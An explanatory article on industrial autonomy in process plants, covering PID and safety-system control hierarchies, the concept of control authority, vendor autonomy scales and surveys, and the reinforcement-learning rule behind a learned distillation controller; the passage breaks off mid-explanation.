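# Industrial autonomy roadmaps and autonomous control trials in process plants

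## How a process plant is controlled and what control authority means

Some suppliers of control systems use the term "industrial autonomy" for plants whose software learns and adapts as it runs the process. These include refineries, gas plants, chemical plants and similar sites, where liquids and gases move through vessels, columns and pipes day and night. Nearly all of them already use automation, meaning software that follows rules an engineer fixed in advance. A few have gone further and let a learned controller move valves. At a chemical plant in Japan, such a controller ran a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022, having learned the task by trial and error in a simulator. Most published accounts of these projects come from the companies that sell the software or use it. A learned controller joins a hierarchy of older controllers, human operators and safety systems, and its place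 in that hierarchy determines how much good or harm it can do.

### One column and one level

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated column that separates acetone from isopropanol and whose loops, limits and trip values are all published. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom in a vessel called the reboiler. The vapor rises through ten trays while liquid runs down over them, and at each tray the vapor gains acetone, the lighter substance, and the liquid gains isopropanol. At the top, a water-cooled condenser turns the vapor back into liquid, which collects in a drum. Pumps return part of this liquid to the column as reflux and send the rest out as product, about four tonnes of acetone an hour at 94% purity. The rest of the liquid at the bottom, mostly isopropanol, leaves the column there. The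 plant is hypothetical, and its designers changed the upstream reaction to run in a liquid, but they arranged the control loops conventionally.

A process variable is any measured quantity in the plant, such as a temperature, pressure, flow or level. The manipulated variable (MV) is what a controller changes to influence it, usually the opening of a valve. The setpoint is the value the controller tries to hold. Yokogawa, the Japanese control-system supplier behind the 2022 trial, calls it the set value. Five pairings of process and manipulated variables keep the simulated column steady. Reflux corrects the temperature at the top, steam corrects the temperature at the bottom, and cooling water corrects the pressure. Controllers hold the levels in the drum and the reboiler by adjusting how fast liquid leaves each vessel.

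If the reboiler holds too little liquid, for example, its heating surface runs dry, and if it holds too much, the liquid backs up into the column. A transmitter on the vessel measures the level and sends it as an electrical signal to the distributed control system (DCS), which consists of the plant's main control computers, the operators' screens and the input and output connections. A small program in the DCS compares the measurement with the setpoint, calculates a new output and sends it to the valve on the bottom outlet, which opens or closes a little. The level changes and the cycle repeats, once a minute in the simulation and commonly every second or faster in a real plant.

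The rule in that program is almost always PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

u = b + Kp · [ e + (1/Ti) · ∫ e dt + Td · de/dt ], with e = setpoint − process variable

Here u is the output to the valve, b is the output under normal conditions, and Kp, Ti and Td are numbers that an engineer tunes. The first term in the brackets reacts to the present error, the integral to the accumulated error, and the derivative to the speed at which the error changes. The simulated loops omit the derivative term. For the reboiler level, Vyas and Mercangöz chose a gain Kp of −6 and an integral time Ti of two hours. The minus sign makes a high level open the valve. If the level is 2 kmol (kilomoles, a count of molecules) above its setpoint, the proportional term raises the output at once by 12 units. The integral term adds 0.1 unit per minute if the error stays constant, or another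 12 units in two hours. Without the integral term, a lasting change in the feed would leave the level permanently off its setpoint.

In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, Desborough and Miller put the share of controllers using PID at 97%, drawing on a survey of 11,600 controllers at eighteen sites that Honeywell, another supplier, made in 2000. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) still relies on this figure to show that PID dominates. Desborough and Miller attribute PID's dominance to the fact that it works well in the vast majority of cases, engineers understand it, and it comes built into every control system. Any other feedback rule, including a learned controller, needs custom programming, which they estimate can take up to a hundred times the effort.

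### Above and beside the loop

Engineers can connect two loops in a cascade, where the level controller sends its output to a second controller as a setpoint. The second controller measures the flow through the bottom outlet and moves the valve to keep the flow at that setpoint. If the downstream pressure changes, the flow loop corrects for it within seconds, before the level has moved.

Advanced process control (APC) works one level above the PID loops. It uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and gives the loops their setpoints in real time (Yokogawa, 2022). Its best-known form is model predictive control (MPC). According to Desborough and Miller, commercial MPC works almost entirely as an optimizer that pushes a plant toward its profitable limits, and plants do not usually run it during startup or shutdown. Yokogawa adds that APC works poorly under conditions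 such as rapid vaporization, large changes in the raw material and changes in the machinery. Yokogawa sells a product that competes with APC, but these are familiar limits of any controller whose model describes normal operation.

Operators can intervene in every control layer from the DCS screens. They can change a setpoint, switch a controller off, move a valve directly or alter the limits within which the APC works. Desborough and Miller estimate that an operator makes hundreds of such interventions per shift. Many are prompted by alarms, which only alert the operator that a variable has crossed a limit.

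An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds; for example, it may stop a pump from starting until an upstream valve is open. Many interlocks run inside the DCS. A safety instrumented system (SIS) brings the process to a safe state when a variable passes a limit, and it has its own sensors, logic and valves so that a fault in the DCS does not also disable the protection. The eleven protective functions in the Imperial College simulation belong to the SIS. An operator may request any reboiler level between 18 and 46 kmol. At 51.76 kmol the SIS stops the feed and the upstream reactor, which counts as a plant stop. At 12.08 kmol it shuts off the steam and the bottom outlet. Each action stays in force until the level has recovered and someone resets it. Vyas and Mercangöz chose these values for their benchmark without a formal hazard study, so the values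 illustrate the arrangement but are not a guide to real settings.

The model follows the usual order of command. The PID loop outputs a request, and an operator, or software acting at the operator's level, may change the setpoint behind it. The SIS may then override the result, and the final effect depends on the valve's physical condition. No software above the SIS can cancel its commands, but the SIS cannot correct a faulty valve. If it commands a vent to open fully, a vent with a capacity fault will still pass only part of the gas.

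### Why some loops stay in manual

Each loop has a mode. In manual, the operator chooses the valve opening and the controller does nothing. In automatic, the controller moves the valve to hold a setpoint the operator enters. In cascade, the setpoint comes from another controller. If an operator switches the inner loop of a cascade to automatic, the outer controller may go on calculating, but its output no longer reaches the valve. When a loop goes from manual back to automatic, the DCS normally resets the integral term so that the first automatic output equals the last manual one. Engineers call this bumpless transfer, and any handover between a person and a learned controller needs something like it.

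Operators have good and bad reasons for leaving a loop in manual. Nash (2020), president of the loop-monitoring company Control Station, writes that they take over critical or dangerous loops running close to a limit, and that many feel safer controlling the valve themselves. Control Station's *Using Mode Changes to Uncover Tuning Issues* explains that engineers tune a loop for a general operating range, so a change in production rate can make the tuning unsuitable. In ethylene plants, for example, operators put loops in manual while they swap cracking heaters, according to AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems*. Control Station's *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* also cites lack of training. Few people are available to fix these problems. Desborough and Miller estimate that one control engineer typically looks after two to four hundred loops. According to Yokogawa,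 rain can cool a column so suddenly that experienced operators halt the automatic control and set the values themselves, and the loops in the Japanese trial had only ever run by hand.

Companies that sell control software often cite figures for how many loops run in manual or perform poorly. In *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, an abstract from Yokogawa's American subsidiary, Van der Bijl (2023) writes that up to 30% of loops are in manual and more than 65% underperform, and attributes the figures to unnamed experts. Yokogawa's product page for csTuner, a tuning tool, attributes the same figures to "some estimates". Nash, the president of Control Station, whose technology is in csTuner, traces both to a 1993 article by David Ender, president of a firm called Techmation. Ender drew on projects at hundreds of plants, but he wrote before plants had the data archives and software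 to analyze loops in bulk, and Nash calls the findings anecdotal. According to Nash, Ender's figure for loops in manual was "more than 30 percent", which is now cited as up to 30%.

The number has also been attributed to other sources. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) credits 30% to a 2015 work by Starr. Automation World's *Measure First to Improve Control System Performance* (2014) gives 20 to 30%, or 600 to 900 loops in a refinery with 3,000. Valmet, a supplier of automation to paper mills and other plants, gives 30% for a typical plant.

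Two data sets come closer to a measurement. Desborough and Miller report that 36% of 26,000 PID controllers were "open loop", meaning they spent more than 30% of the sampled time either in manual or with their output stuck at a limit. Some of those loops, such as a bypass used only at startup, were supposed to be in that state. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the share as almost 30% and attributes all of it to operators. Nash's own count covers 116 plants, where 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode and another 5% did so occasionally. These plants buy loop monitoring, so they probably maintain their loops better than most, and "outside normal mode" may include a cascade loop running in plain automatic. The 30% figure comes from one company president's experience from 1993, and the best recent count is about half as large. A learned controller would also not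 fix every loop in manual. Valmet treats manual loops as a symptom of faulty instruments, sticking valves and poor tuning, and a new algorithm would not repair a sticking valve.

### Automation, autonomy and learning by trial

Yokogawa's *IA2IA, what it means* ("industrial automation to industrial autonomy") defines automation as a sequence of highly structured, pre-programmed tasks that need human oversight and intervention. It defines industrial autonomy as the condition in which "plant assets and operations have learning and adaptive capabilities" that let them respond with minimal human interaction, freeing operators for higher-level optimization. Yokogawa ranks plants from level 0, largely manual, to level 5, fully autonomous. At level 3, people orchestrate a selection of autonomous components. Yokogawa describes level 5, where software is responsible for all safety-critical functions,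 as highly idealized. Giving software that responsibility would be a much larger step than improving a controller, because plants now keep those functions in a separate system with fixed logic.

The definition depends on whether software learns and doesn't specify what the software may control. A PID loop moves a valve without learning anything, while a learned model might do no more than display a suggestion. A controller that trained in a simulator and then ran on the plant with its rule frozen is also hard to classify, because on the plant it adapts no more than a PID loop does.

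The Japanese trial used reinforcement learning (RL), in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain RL with a vessel whose state is its temperature and a concentration. An action changes the coolant flow or the reactant feed, and the vessel then moves to a new state, which isn't always the expected one. High coolant flow might lower the temperature nine times in ten and, because of some disturbance, leave it unchanged the tenth time. After each step the software receives a reward, which *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) defines as a number measuring how good that action was in that state. Bloor and colleagues equivalently use a cost to be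 minimized. An engineer designs the reward, for instance by penalizing distance from the target and energy use. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and training adjusts it until the expected sum of rewards is as high as the method can make it. Yokogawa developed its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Bloor and colleagues caution that standard RL does not by itself guarantee a stable loop or one that settles exactly on its setpoint, both of which control engineers ordinarily require.

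### Control authority

A plant's safety depends more on what its software can change than on whether the software learns. Control authority describes which variables a controller writes (a valve opening, a setpoint, or only a line of advice on a screen), how many it writes, over what range, how fast, under what conditions, and who or what can take control back. The table compares three familiar controllers on one column in these terms. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

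| | Operator | PID loop on the reboiler level | APC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable written | Setpoints; valve openings when a loop is in manual | Opening of the bottom outlet valve | Setpoints of PID loops |
| How many | All five loops | One | Three: reflux, steam, pressure |
| Range | Level setpoint 30–70%; valves 0–100% | 5–95% open | Within 4% of a value the operator has approved |
| Speed | One change at a time, as often as needed | Up to 2% of valve travel per second | One move a minute, at most 0.5% |
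| Conditions | Always, including startup | Loop in automatic or cascade, transmitter healthy | Feed above 60% of design, all three loops in cascade |
| Who can take it back | Shift supervisor; interlocks and SIS | Operator; interlocks and SIS | Operator; interlocks and SIS |

The PID loop acts fastest and can use almost the full travel of its valve, but it worries few people because it does one simple thing by a formula an engineer can check on paper. The APC moves slowly and within a narrow band, but it moves three things together for reasons an operator may find hard to reconstruct. The operator has the widest authority of the three, limited in practice by how much the operator can attend to.

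The authority a controller has on paper can differ from the authority it has in use. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of MPC installations were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by clamping their limits. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* also describes operators in refineries and petrochemical plants disabling controllers or narrowing their limits. An account of a learned controller that gives only the configured limits may therefore overstate what the controller did. Limits on a controller's outputs also do not guarantee that the process stays safe. Vyas and Mercangöz note that a request within their permitted setpoint ranges can still lead to an unsafe trajectory.

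The first of the six questions can be answered on a scale, and Yokogawa's 2022 release describes its levels by dividing the use of AI in plant control into three types. In the type Yokogawa calls autonomous control, the AI directly enters the manipulated variable, in practice the valve opening. In another, the plant already has PID or APC, and the AI enters the set value in place of the operator. In the remaining type, the AI suggests a set value and a person decides whether to use it. The first two are closed loop because the AI's output reaches the plant without a person entering it. The last is advisory mode, which engineers also call open loop, though Desborough and Miller use that phrase for idle controllers. Yokogawa's 2022 claim to a world first covered only autonomous control and rested on the company's own survey.

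The types of control authority differ most in what happens when the AI stops. Fallback is the return of a loop to its former controller or to an operator. If the AI was only giving advice, the plant stays as it was. If it was entering setpoints, the PID loops underneath can keep holding the last ones, which gives the operator some time. If it was moving a valve that no PID loop had ever controlled successfully, a person has to take over the valve by hand. By this measure, an AI that writes setpoints has the same kind of authority that APC has had for decades, even if it calculates them in a new way.

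One use of learning falls outside Yokogawa's three types. Bloor and colleagues describe RL systems that leave the PID loop in place and adjust its tuning. The software changes how strongly the loop moves the valve without writing a valve opening or a setpoint itself, and a bad gain can make a steady loop oscillate.

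## What companies say they intend in roadmaps and surveys

Yokogawa's three types of AI control describe what a single piece of software may write to a plant. Its roadmap, "Industrial Automation to Industrial Autonomy" or IA2IA, covers whole plants and companies and ranks them from 0 to 5. Other suppliers and user associations publish similar scales, and market researchers have asked process companies where they stand and where they expect to be by 2030. The answers are good evidence of what companies hope for and where they plan to spend money, but much weaker evidence of which valves or setpoints any plant has handed to software.

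### Yokogawa's scale, level by level

Yokogawa's *What is IA2IA?* describes Levels 0 (manual) and 1 (semi-automated) together. Plants at these levels have few instruments. Workers follow instructions and keep records on paper, while the control system runs some production steps, mainly those where people tend to make mistakes.

At Level 2 (automated), the control system runs most of production and helps with maintenance and workflow. People are responsible for safe operation and step in whenever something leaves the normal range. Conventional PID loops and most advanced process control (APC) belong at this level, so a refinery that has used both for decades may still be at Level 2. In *A Journey Toward Autonomous Operations*, Yokogawa places most process companies at this level or below.

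Yokogawa's *Accelerate Your Journey* says a company needs sound data management and reliable basic automation before it moves further toward autonomy. This is sensible because a learned controller depends on the same transmitters and valves as a PID loop. The 2022 trial in Japan didn't quite follow this advice, because the AI took over loops that operators had always run by hand.

At Level 3, the semi-autonomous stage, people coordinate a mixture of learning components and conventional automation. In Yokogawa's *A Digital Transformation Leaders' Guide to Industrial Autonomy*, each component at this stage has a single purpose, such as detecting anomalies, finding root causes, predicting quality or controlling the process. Operators monitor the systems and remain responsible for safety, and an advisory system supports their decisions. The operating company keeps its data on site or partly in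 the cloud and begins moving it into one common store. An anomaly detector and a process controller can both count as Level 3 components, so the level doesn't show how much control authority a plant's software has.

At Level 4, autonomous orchestration, most assets run autonomously and software coordinates them for production, safety and maintenance, but only under certain conditions. Yokogawa says that making the components work together as one system takes cloud computing, open and modular software and a shared information model of the plant. Fewer people work at the plant, mostly in oversight, and AI guides their decisions. Operators must take control if the conditions for autonomous operation no longer hold. A smaller crew that does less of the day-to-day control would therefore have to take over when the plant is already behaving unusually.

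At Level 5, autonomous operations, a single "master" controller directs several sites and the control room is empty, while people design new processes and improve old ones. Under Yokogawa's definition, the software responds, within a "secure bounded domain", to situations that nobody anticipated or programmed it to handle, and is responsible for all safety-critical functions. By contrast, engineers fix the limits and responses of a safety instrumented system (SIS) in advance. The definition leaves open whether a separate SIS would remain beneath the software. Elsewhere in the *Guide*, Yokogawa suggests that a facility might fully automate its operations, maintenance and incident management to keep people out of danger.

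Yokogawa's descriptions of Level 5 vary. The *Guide* calls it "futuristic", and *What are autonomous operations?* says humans play "zero role" in it. On its current IA2IA page, Yokogawa promises systems that manage the entire value chain without human intervention, but also describes AI as a "strategic advisor", a role with much less authority. Yokogawa has also added a stage above Level 5, symbiotic autonomy, in which companies in different industries connect their operations to trade data and resources. This stage would give software no further authority over valves.

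The model covers planning, supply chains, engineering, maintenance and field work as well as process control. In Control Global's *Industrial autonomy*, people do field work themselves at the low levels, the system identifies tasks and gives workers instructions at the middle levels, and robots make the rounds and collect samples at the top. A company can therefore move far up the scale by adding robots and scheduling software, without changing its control loops.

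### Other scales for the same plants

In 2020, ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research and consulting firm, published the autonomy scale that surveys use most. Its Level 2 is the ordinary control loop. Level 3 adds logic for foreseeable problems, so a batch controller might detect an abnormal condition and stop before it makes bad product. At Level 4, software might detect that a pump is about to fail, switch to the standby pump and tell the operators, who then repair the first pump and return the system to its autonomous state. At Level 5, humans may not need to intervene.

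WIB and NAMUR, two associations of process-industry companies that use automation, have since rewritten the upper half of ARC's scale. NAMUR had already suggested three levels in its 2016 recommendation on remote operation. Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, of the food company Cargill, the chemical company Nobian and Shell, present the newer version in *Achieving Autonomous Operations*. They found ARC's levels too general to implement. They keep Levels 1 and 2 as the foundation and define the rest by how long a process unit runs without human intervention. They also set out what a plant must add in equipment, process control and production management to move up each level.

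The table compares the three scales. Where a scale names no one for a given task, the cell says so.

| Level | Yokogawa | ARC Advisory Group | Litjens and colleagues (WIB/NAMUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Control: people. Abnormal situations: people | Control: people. Abnormal situations: people | Fully manual; not developed further |
| 1 | Control: people and automation share it. Abnormal situations: people | Control: people, using data from the system. Abnormal situations: people | Foundation; not redefined |
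| 2 | Control: mostly automation, under human oversight. Abnormal situations: people | Control: loops hold setpoints. Abnormal situations: no one named | Control: traditional automation. Abnormal situations: operators |
| 3 | Control: learning components and automation, coordinated by people. Abnormal situations: operators responsible for safety | Control: automation with added logic. Abnormal situations: software if foreseen, people if not | Control: selected units semi-autonomous. Abnormal situations: people, outside defined conditions |
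| 4 | Control: mostly autonomous systems, under set conditions. Abnormal situations: operators take over when the conditions fail | Control: software in certain situations. Abnormal situations: software reacts, people repair and restore | Control: selected units run themselves between planned shutdowns. Abnormal situations: software on those units, people on the rest |
| 5 | Control: software. Abnormal situations: software | Control: software. Abnormal situations: software; people may be far away | Control: software on all units. Abnormal situations: software, even when instruments fail |
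| Software authority over safety functions | Yes, at Level 5 | None stated at any level | None stated at any level; no compromise on safety |

The same autonomy level can describe quite different plants. Litjens and colleagues give the example of a chemical company that moves from traditional control at Level 2 to Level 3 by adding feedforward control, which acts on a measured disturbance before it affects the product, and model predictive control (MPC). Refineries have used MPC for decades, and it does not learn while it runs, but Yokogawa requires learning and adaptive components at Level 3.

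The company then connects its controls to software that recognizes whether the plant is starting up, running normally or shutting down, and responds accordingly. At this point, Level 4, most process steps run on their own. Engineers can write such logic in advance, so this step doesn't need AI either. At Level 5, the plant switches to backup sensors or other control modes when an important instrument fails, its control loops adapt to changing conditions, and it keeps running until the next planned shutdown. Someone could check a plant's records for unexpected stops caused by breakdowns, or for people intervening every night, either of which would mean the plant falls short of Level 5.

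Only Yokogawa gives software responsibility for safety functions. ACHEMA, a trade fair for the process industries, takes the opposite position in a 2026 trend report by the journalist and chemical engineer Armin Scheuermann. He writes that functional safety under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, remains a separate layer even in an autonomous plant. The AI can optimize only within defined operating limits, and an independent system prevents dangerous conditions. A supplier would find it hard to sell a refinery a system without that separate layer today, so Yokogawa's Level 5 is probably more a distant ideal than a product plan.

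### The comparison with self-driving cars

The car industry rates autonomy on a scale from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive anywhere by itself. The Swiss-Swedish supplier ABB adapted this scale for industry in 2018. In *Autonomous systems*, ABB's own review of the following five years, Isaksson and Gamer write that self-driving cars inspired ABB's six levels, and that the company expected autonomy to come first in similar machines such as mining vehicles, ships and cranes. Germany's Industry 4.0 program published ABB's levels in 2019.

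Isaksson and Gamer think some industrial uses may reach Levels 4 or 5 sooner than cars, because mines and process plants are fenced and well controlled and the people inside have safety training, whereas cars operate among the general public. This is a good argument for a driverless truck in a mine, where the main danger is hitting someone, but a weaker one for a refinery, where a fence doesn't stop a cloud of flammable vapor. A car in difficulty can also usually slow down and stop, while a distillation column that stops still holds hot, pressurized liquid, and operators have to manage the shutdown and later the startup.

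A refinery can have 3,000 control loops, whereas a car has one driver who steers, accelerates and brakes. ARC notes that different units and lines in the same plant are likely to be at different levels of autonomy, so a single number for a plant or a whole company is an average across them.

The examples come mostly from vehicles too. ARC illustrates its Level 5 with haul trucks in a mine. Isaksson and Gamer report 96 haul trucks that the manufacturer Epiroc is converting to driverless operation at an Australian mine, a robot that places explosives underground, and a tugboat in Singapore that steers around obstacles. Their main example from oil and gas is the "one button start-up" of a Norwegian gas field, which saves operators about 5,000 clicks and up to ten hours. ABB built this by automating what it and the field's operator, Equinor, had learned over many years of running platforms, which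 is automation by Yokogawa's definition.

ABB's ambitions for process plants go further. In 2023 it began a research project to have several software agents control all or large sections of a plant. It also agreed to fund a post in autonomous industrial systems at Imperial College London from 2021 to 2025. The post went to Mehmet Mercangöz, a former ABB employee who later helped design the simulated acetone column described above.

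### Yokogawa's surveys of 2020 and 2021

The best-known forecast for autonomous plants comes from a survey that the research company Omdia ran for Yokogawa in June and July 2020. Omdia surveyed 504 decision-makers in oil and gas, chemicals, petrochemicals, pharmaceuticals and power generation, according to Control Global's *Two-thirds of process firms expect autonomous operations* (2020). They answered 17 questions, which were meant to "validate assumptions and quantify insights", according to Yokogawa's *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy* (2020).

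In a survey reported by Yokogawa, 64% of respondents expected their primary operations to be fully autonomous by 2030. *Process industry anticipates autonomous operations* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2020) gives regional figures of 71% in Asia-Pacific, 58% in North America and 56% in Western Europe. According to Yokogawa, only 1% expected to see Level 5 in 2020 and 19% in 2023. The headline on Yokogawa's release (2020) described the respondents who expected full autonomy by 2030 as "two-thirds of process industry companies", although the survey counted people.

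Among respondents, 64% said they were already running or piloting semi-autonomous or autonomous operations, 89% planned to increase autonomy, and 67% expected significant automation of most decisions in plant operations by 2023. When asked about major investments over the next three years, 51% named cybersecurity, 47% cloud computing and data analysis, and 42% AI. The timing may have raised all of these numbers, because plants that needed fewer people on site looked especially attractive in the first summer of the pandemic. A majority expected to invest more in autonomy because of COVID-19, and 36% ranked remote operations among the uses for that money.

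In September 2021, Omdia surveyed companies a second time, questioning 534 people at 390 companies in seven markets about how they were putting autonomy into practice. Some companies therefore had more than one respondent. Miller reports in *Survey Charts Industrial Autonomy Progress in Sustainability* that 51% said they were scaling autonomy projects across several facilities and business functions, and 19% had deployed a project in at least one. If no one gave both answers, 70% had at least one autonomy project in use.

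The published results don't separate the kinds of autonomy respondents had in use, and an inspection drone and a learned valve controller would both count as autonomy projects. Respondents also rated the effect that autonomy would have on particular applications within three years. Of these respondents, 45% expected a significant effect on environmental sustainability, including energy and water use, 43% on robotic surveillance and inspection, 42% on process optimization with AI, and 41% on supply chains.

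Yokogawa (2022) reports that almost half of respondents named the lack of a clear roadmap as their most significant challenge. The company's head of marketing concluded that customers need a defined roadmap and "the right partner to develop it", both of which Yokogawa sells. Still, this answer is more informative than the optimistic ones, because a sponsor has little reason to make its customers seem unsure of their direction. It also suggests that many companies were buying individual tools without having decided how much authority the software should eventually have.

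### Schneider Electric's survey of 2025

Schneider Electric, a French supplier of control and power equipment, commissioned a newer survey from the polling firm Censuswide. It covers 400 senior people from energy and chemical companies in twelve countries, and Soyka (2026) notes in *Global Autonomous Adoption* that they included plant managers. The fieldwork took place in September and October 2025, according to Pune Prahar's *India emerges as one of the most advanced markets for autonomous energy*. The survey asked respondents to rate, on ARC's scale, the level of autonomy their organizations had reached and the level they wanted.

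The average answer was 3.52 for the present and 4.02 for 2030. Schneider Electric's *Global Study Shows Energy Industry Ramping Up Investment in Autonomous Operations* (2026) used the first figure to announce that organizations "already report operating at 70% autonomy". The notes to editors give 70% as the "percentage equivalent" of 3.52, which matches 3.52 divided by 5 (0.704). The calculation doesn't mean much, because ARC's levels are ordered descriptions and nobody has shown that each step covers a fifth of the distance to full autonomy. By the same method, a plant with every loop under ordinary PID control would score 40%.

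Schneider also reported that close to a third of operations were already fully autonomous and that the sector was heading for almost half by 2030. The question asked people to rate their organizations, so the third is presumably a share of respondents. If a third of them answered 5, the others averaged about 2.8, just short of the level where software handles foreseeable faults. The 3.52 average would then combine two quite different groups, and there might be few companies near it.

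It is hard to believe that a third of these organizations run plants that need no human intervention, which is what ARC's Level 5 means. Yokogawa's *Realizing Next Normal Business Resilience with Agile Autonomous Operations* says that "very few" companies have reached full autonomy. Respondents may have been thinking of a single unit or an unmanned site, or may have taken "autonomous" to mean "highly automated". Schneider's release itself switches between autonomy and automation, and it uses "full automation" when describing almost half the sector in 2030.

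Schneider gave a much lower estimate four months before it published the average of 3.52. In November 2025, it wrote in *Middle East Sets the Pace for Autonomous Operations in Energy Sector* (2025) that the global energy sector "typically operates at Levels 1 or 2", while many organizations in the Middle East claimed Level 4. It gave no source for the global estimate.

A poll of automation specialists supports the lower number. At NAMUR's general assembly in November 2025, most survey participants placed themselves at Level 2 of a similar scale, according to ACHEMA. About 650 people attended, and the theme was milestones on the way to autonomous plants, as the German research institute ifak reported in *Participation in NAMUR General Assembly 2025* (2025), so the audience was hardly hostile to the idea. ACHEMA doesn't give the question or the number of answers, and NAMUR's members are mostly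 European, so the poll can't refute Schneider's global average. But people who work with control systems probably know better what a plant's software does than executives, who see it mainly through projects and budgets.

In the Schneider survey, 31.5% of respondents called autonomy a critical priority for the next five years, and 44% for the next ten. They cited upfront costs (34%), old systems (30%), resistance within the organization (27%), cybersecurity (26%) and uncertain regulation (25%) as barriers. Among the Middle Eastern respondents, cost efficiency was the strongest reason for adopting autonomy and safety was among the weakest, whereas suppliers usually put safety near the top of their lists of benefits.

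### How the forecasts have held up

The first target dates have passed. In 2020, 19% of respondents to Yokogawa's survey expected fully autonomous operations by 2023. If they meant whole plants, Yokogawa's own findings show they were wrong, since it still finds most workflows at the automated or semi-autonomous level and only some operations at Level 4. The forecast that software would take over most decisions by 2023 cannot be tested, because respondents could interpret "significant automation" very differently.

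In Yokogawa's 2020 survey, almost two thirds of respondents said they were running or piloting semi-autonomous or autonomous operations, and in its 2021 survey half said they were scaling such projects. Yet in March 2022 Yokogawa claimed a world first for an AI that directly moved the valves of one distillation column. If that claim was even roughly right, hardly any of the projects in the two surveys involved a learned controller that directly moved valves. The rest were probably analytics, advice, robots or conventional automation under a newer name.

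The date most companies chose, 2030, is about four years away. Devan Pillay, who heads Schneider's heavy-industry business, told Soyka that the technology "exists today for companies to achieve full autonomy by 2030". Yokogawa is more cautious. In *A Journey Toward Autonomous Operations*, it calls completely autonomous plants unlikely in the short to mid term and expects semi-autonomous companies to stay where they are for a long time while technology, trust and the workforce catch up. For the 64% forecast to come true, most process companies would have to reach Level 5, often from Level 2 on the NAMUR evidence. The average target in Schneider's survey is more modest, only half a level above the present one, but it rests on the same doubtful self-ratings.

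Old plants are one reason for the slow pace. Yokogawa notes that they were not designed to run with fewer staff, though it also sees the largest potential gains there, because these plants use more energy and need more maintenance. New plants can include robots and suitable instruments from the start. According to Scheuermann, this explains some of the difference between the Middle East, which builds more new plants, and Europe, which mostly converts existing ones while they run. He also argues that the highest level of autonomy isn't necessarily the best one for a business, and that a company should first decide which functions to make autonomous and what it expects to gain.

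### Plans with a company's name on them

Commitments that a named company has made in public or paid for are firmer than survey answers, and Scheuermann collects several. The German chemical company BASF says it is moving a "high double-digit number" of its plants toward autonomy. Evonik, another German chemical company, has announced a partnership with Siemens for autonomous chemical plants and describes it as a gradual journey. At the Saudi gas site of Hawiyah, the plan is for a system to evolve "from decision support to autonomous execution". This would turn software that advises operators into software that controls the plant, but no date is given.

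The Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC signed a three-year, $340 million contract with the AI company AIQ for AI agents across its exploration and production business. The agents are meant to combine live data, analysis and decision support, so the contract does not necessarily give software control of any valves.

Suppliers' roadmaps are now very similar. Emerson, Honeywell, ABB and the Chinese supplier Supcon all plan some mixture of open communication standards, AI-based optimization and control software that no longer depends on particular hardware. Scheuermann says hardware-independent software is appealing because a plant could replace an AI model without replacing its control system, which normally stays in place for decades. Such software would also be easier to change, and every change would raise the question of who has tested the new version and what it is allowed to write to.

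Published descriptions often leave unclear whether the software controls the process or only advises operators. In its November 2025 release, Schneider describes a pilot at an ADNOC refinery in which AI "continuously monitors, controls, and optimizes processes" while "supporting operators with intelligent recommendations". The first phrase suggests closed-loop control and the second suggests advisory mode. The software could be doing either, or controlling some variables and giving advice on others.

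## Simulation and laboratory experiments with learned controllers

Roadmaps and surveys don't explain how software would learn to move a valve correctly, or how well it would perform after learning. Research papers cover much of this, and most describe simulations. An RL controller learns partly by making bad moves, and no refinery would let it flood a column just to train it. Ordinary RL algorithms also need a very large number of tries. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute (NAIST) designed FKDPP to reduce that number. The algorithm appeared in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), an IEEE conference paper.

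The algorithm learns by dynamic policy programming. Its kernel lets it handle continuous measurements such as temperatures, and its factorial form keeps the number of possible moves small enough to learn about.

### The learning rule

*Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) sets out the rule for a process with a finite number of states and moves. For every state x and move a, the software stores a number Ψ(x, a), the action preference. The higher the number, the more likely the software is to choose that move in that state. All preferences can start at zero, which makes every move equally likely. After round k of learning, the software replaces each preference with a new one:

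Ψₖ₊₁(x, a) = Ψₖ(x, a) + r(x, a) + γ · E[ MΨₖ(x′) ] − MΨₖ(x)

Here r(x, a) is the reward for making move a in state x, and x′ is the next state. E is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. MΨₖ(x) is the average preference in state x, weighted by how likely the current policy is to choose each move. The last three terms compare the move's reward plus the discounted value of the next state with the value already expected from state x under the current policy, and the move's preference rises if the first is larger.

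The preferences become a policy through the soft-max formula:

πₖ(a | x) = exp(η Ψₖ(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(η Ψₖ(x, b))

πₖ(a | x) is the probability of choosing move a in state x, the sum runs over all available moves b, and η is a positive number that an engineer picks. A large η concentrates the probability on the moves with the highest preferences.

Together, these two formulas keep each new policy close to the last. The subtracted term MΨₖ(x) is the same for every move in a given state, so it cancels in the soft-max formula. The new probability of a move is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(η · q), where q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the only moves are to open or close a valve slightly, each move starts at 50%, η is 1, and q is 1.0 for opening and 0.5 for closing in every round. The probability of opening rises to 62% after one round,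 73% after two and 82% after three. A "greedy" rule, which always takes the move that currently looks best, would jump to 100% after the first round. If noisy data swapped the two values of q in the third round, the probability of opening would fall only from 73% to 62%, while the greedy rule would switch from always opening to always closing.

Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, explain the same property through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

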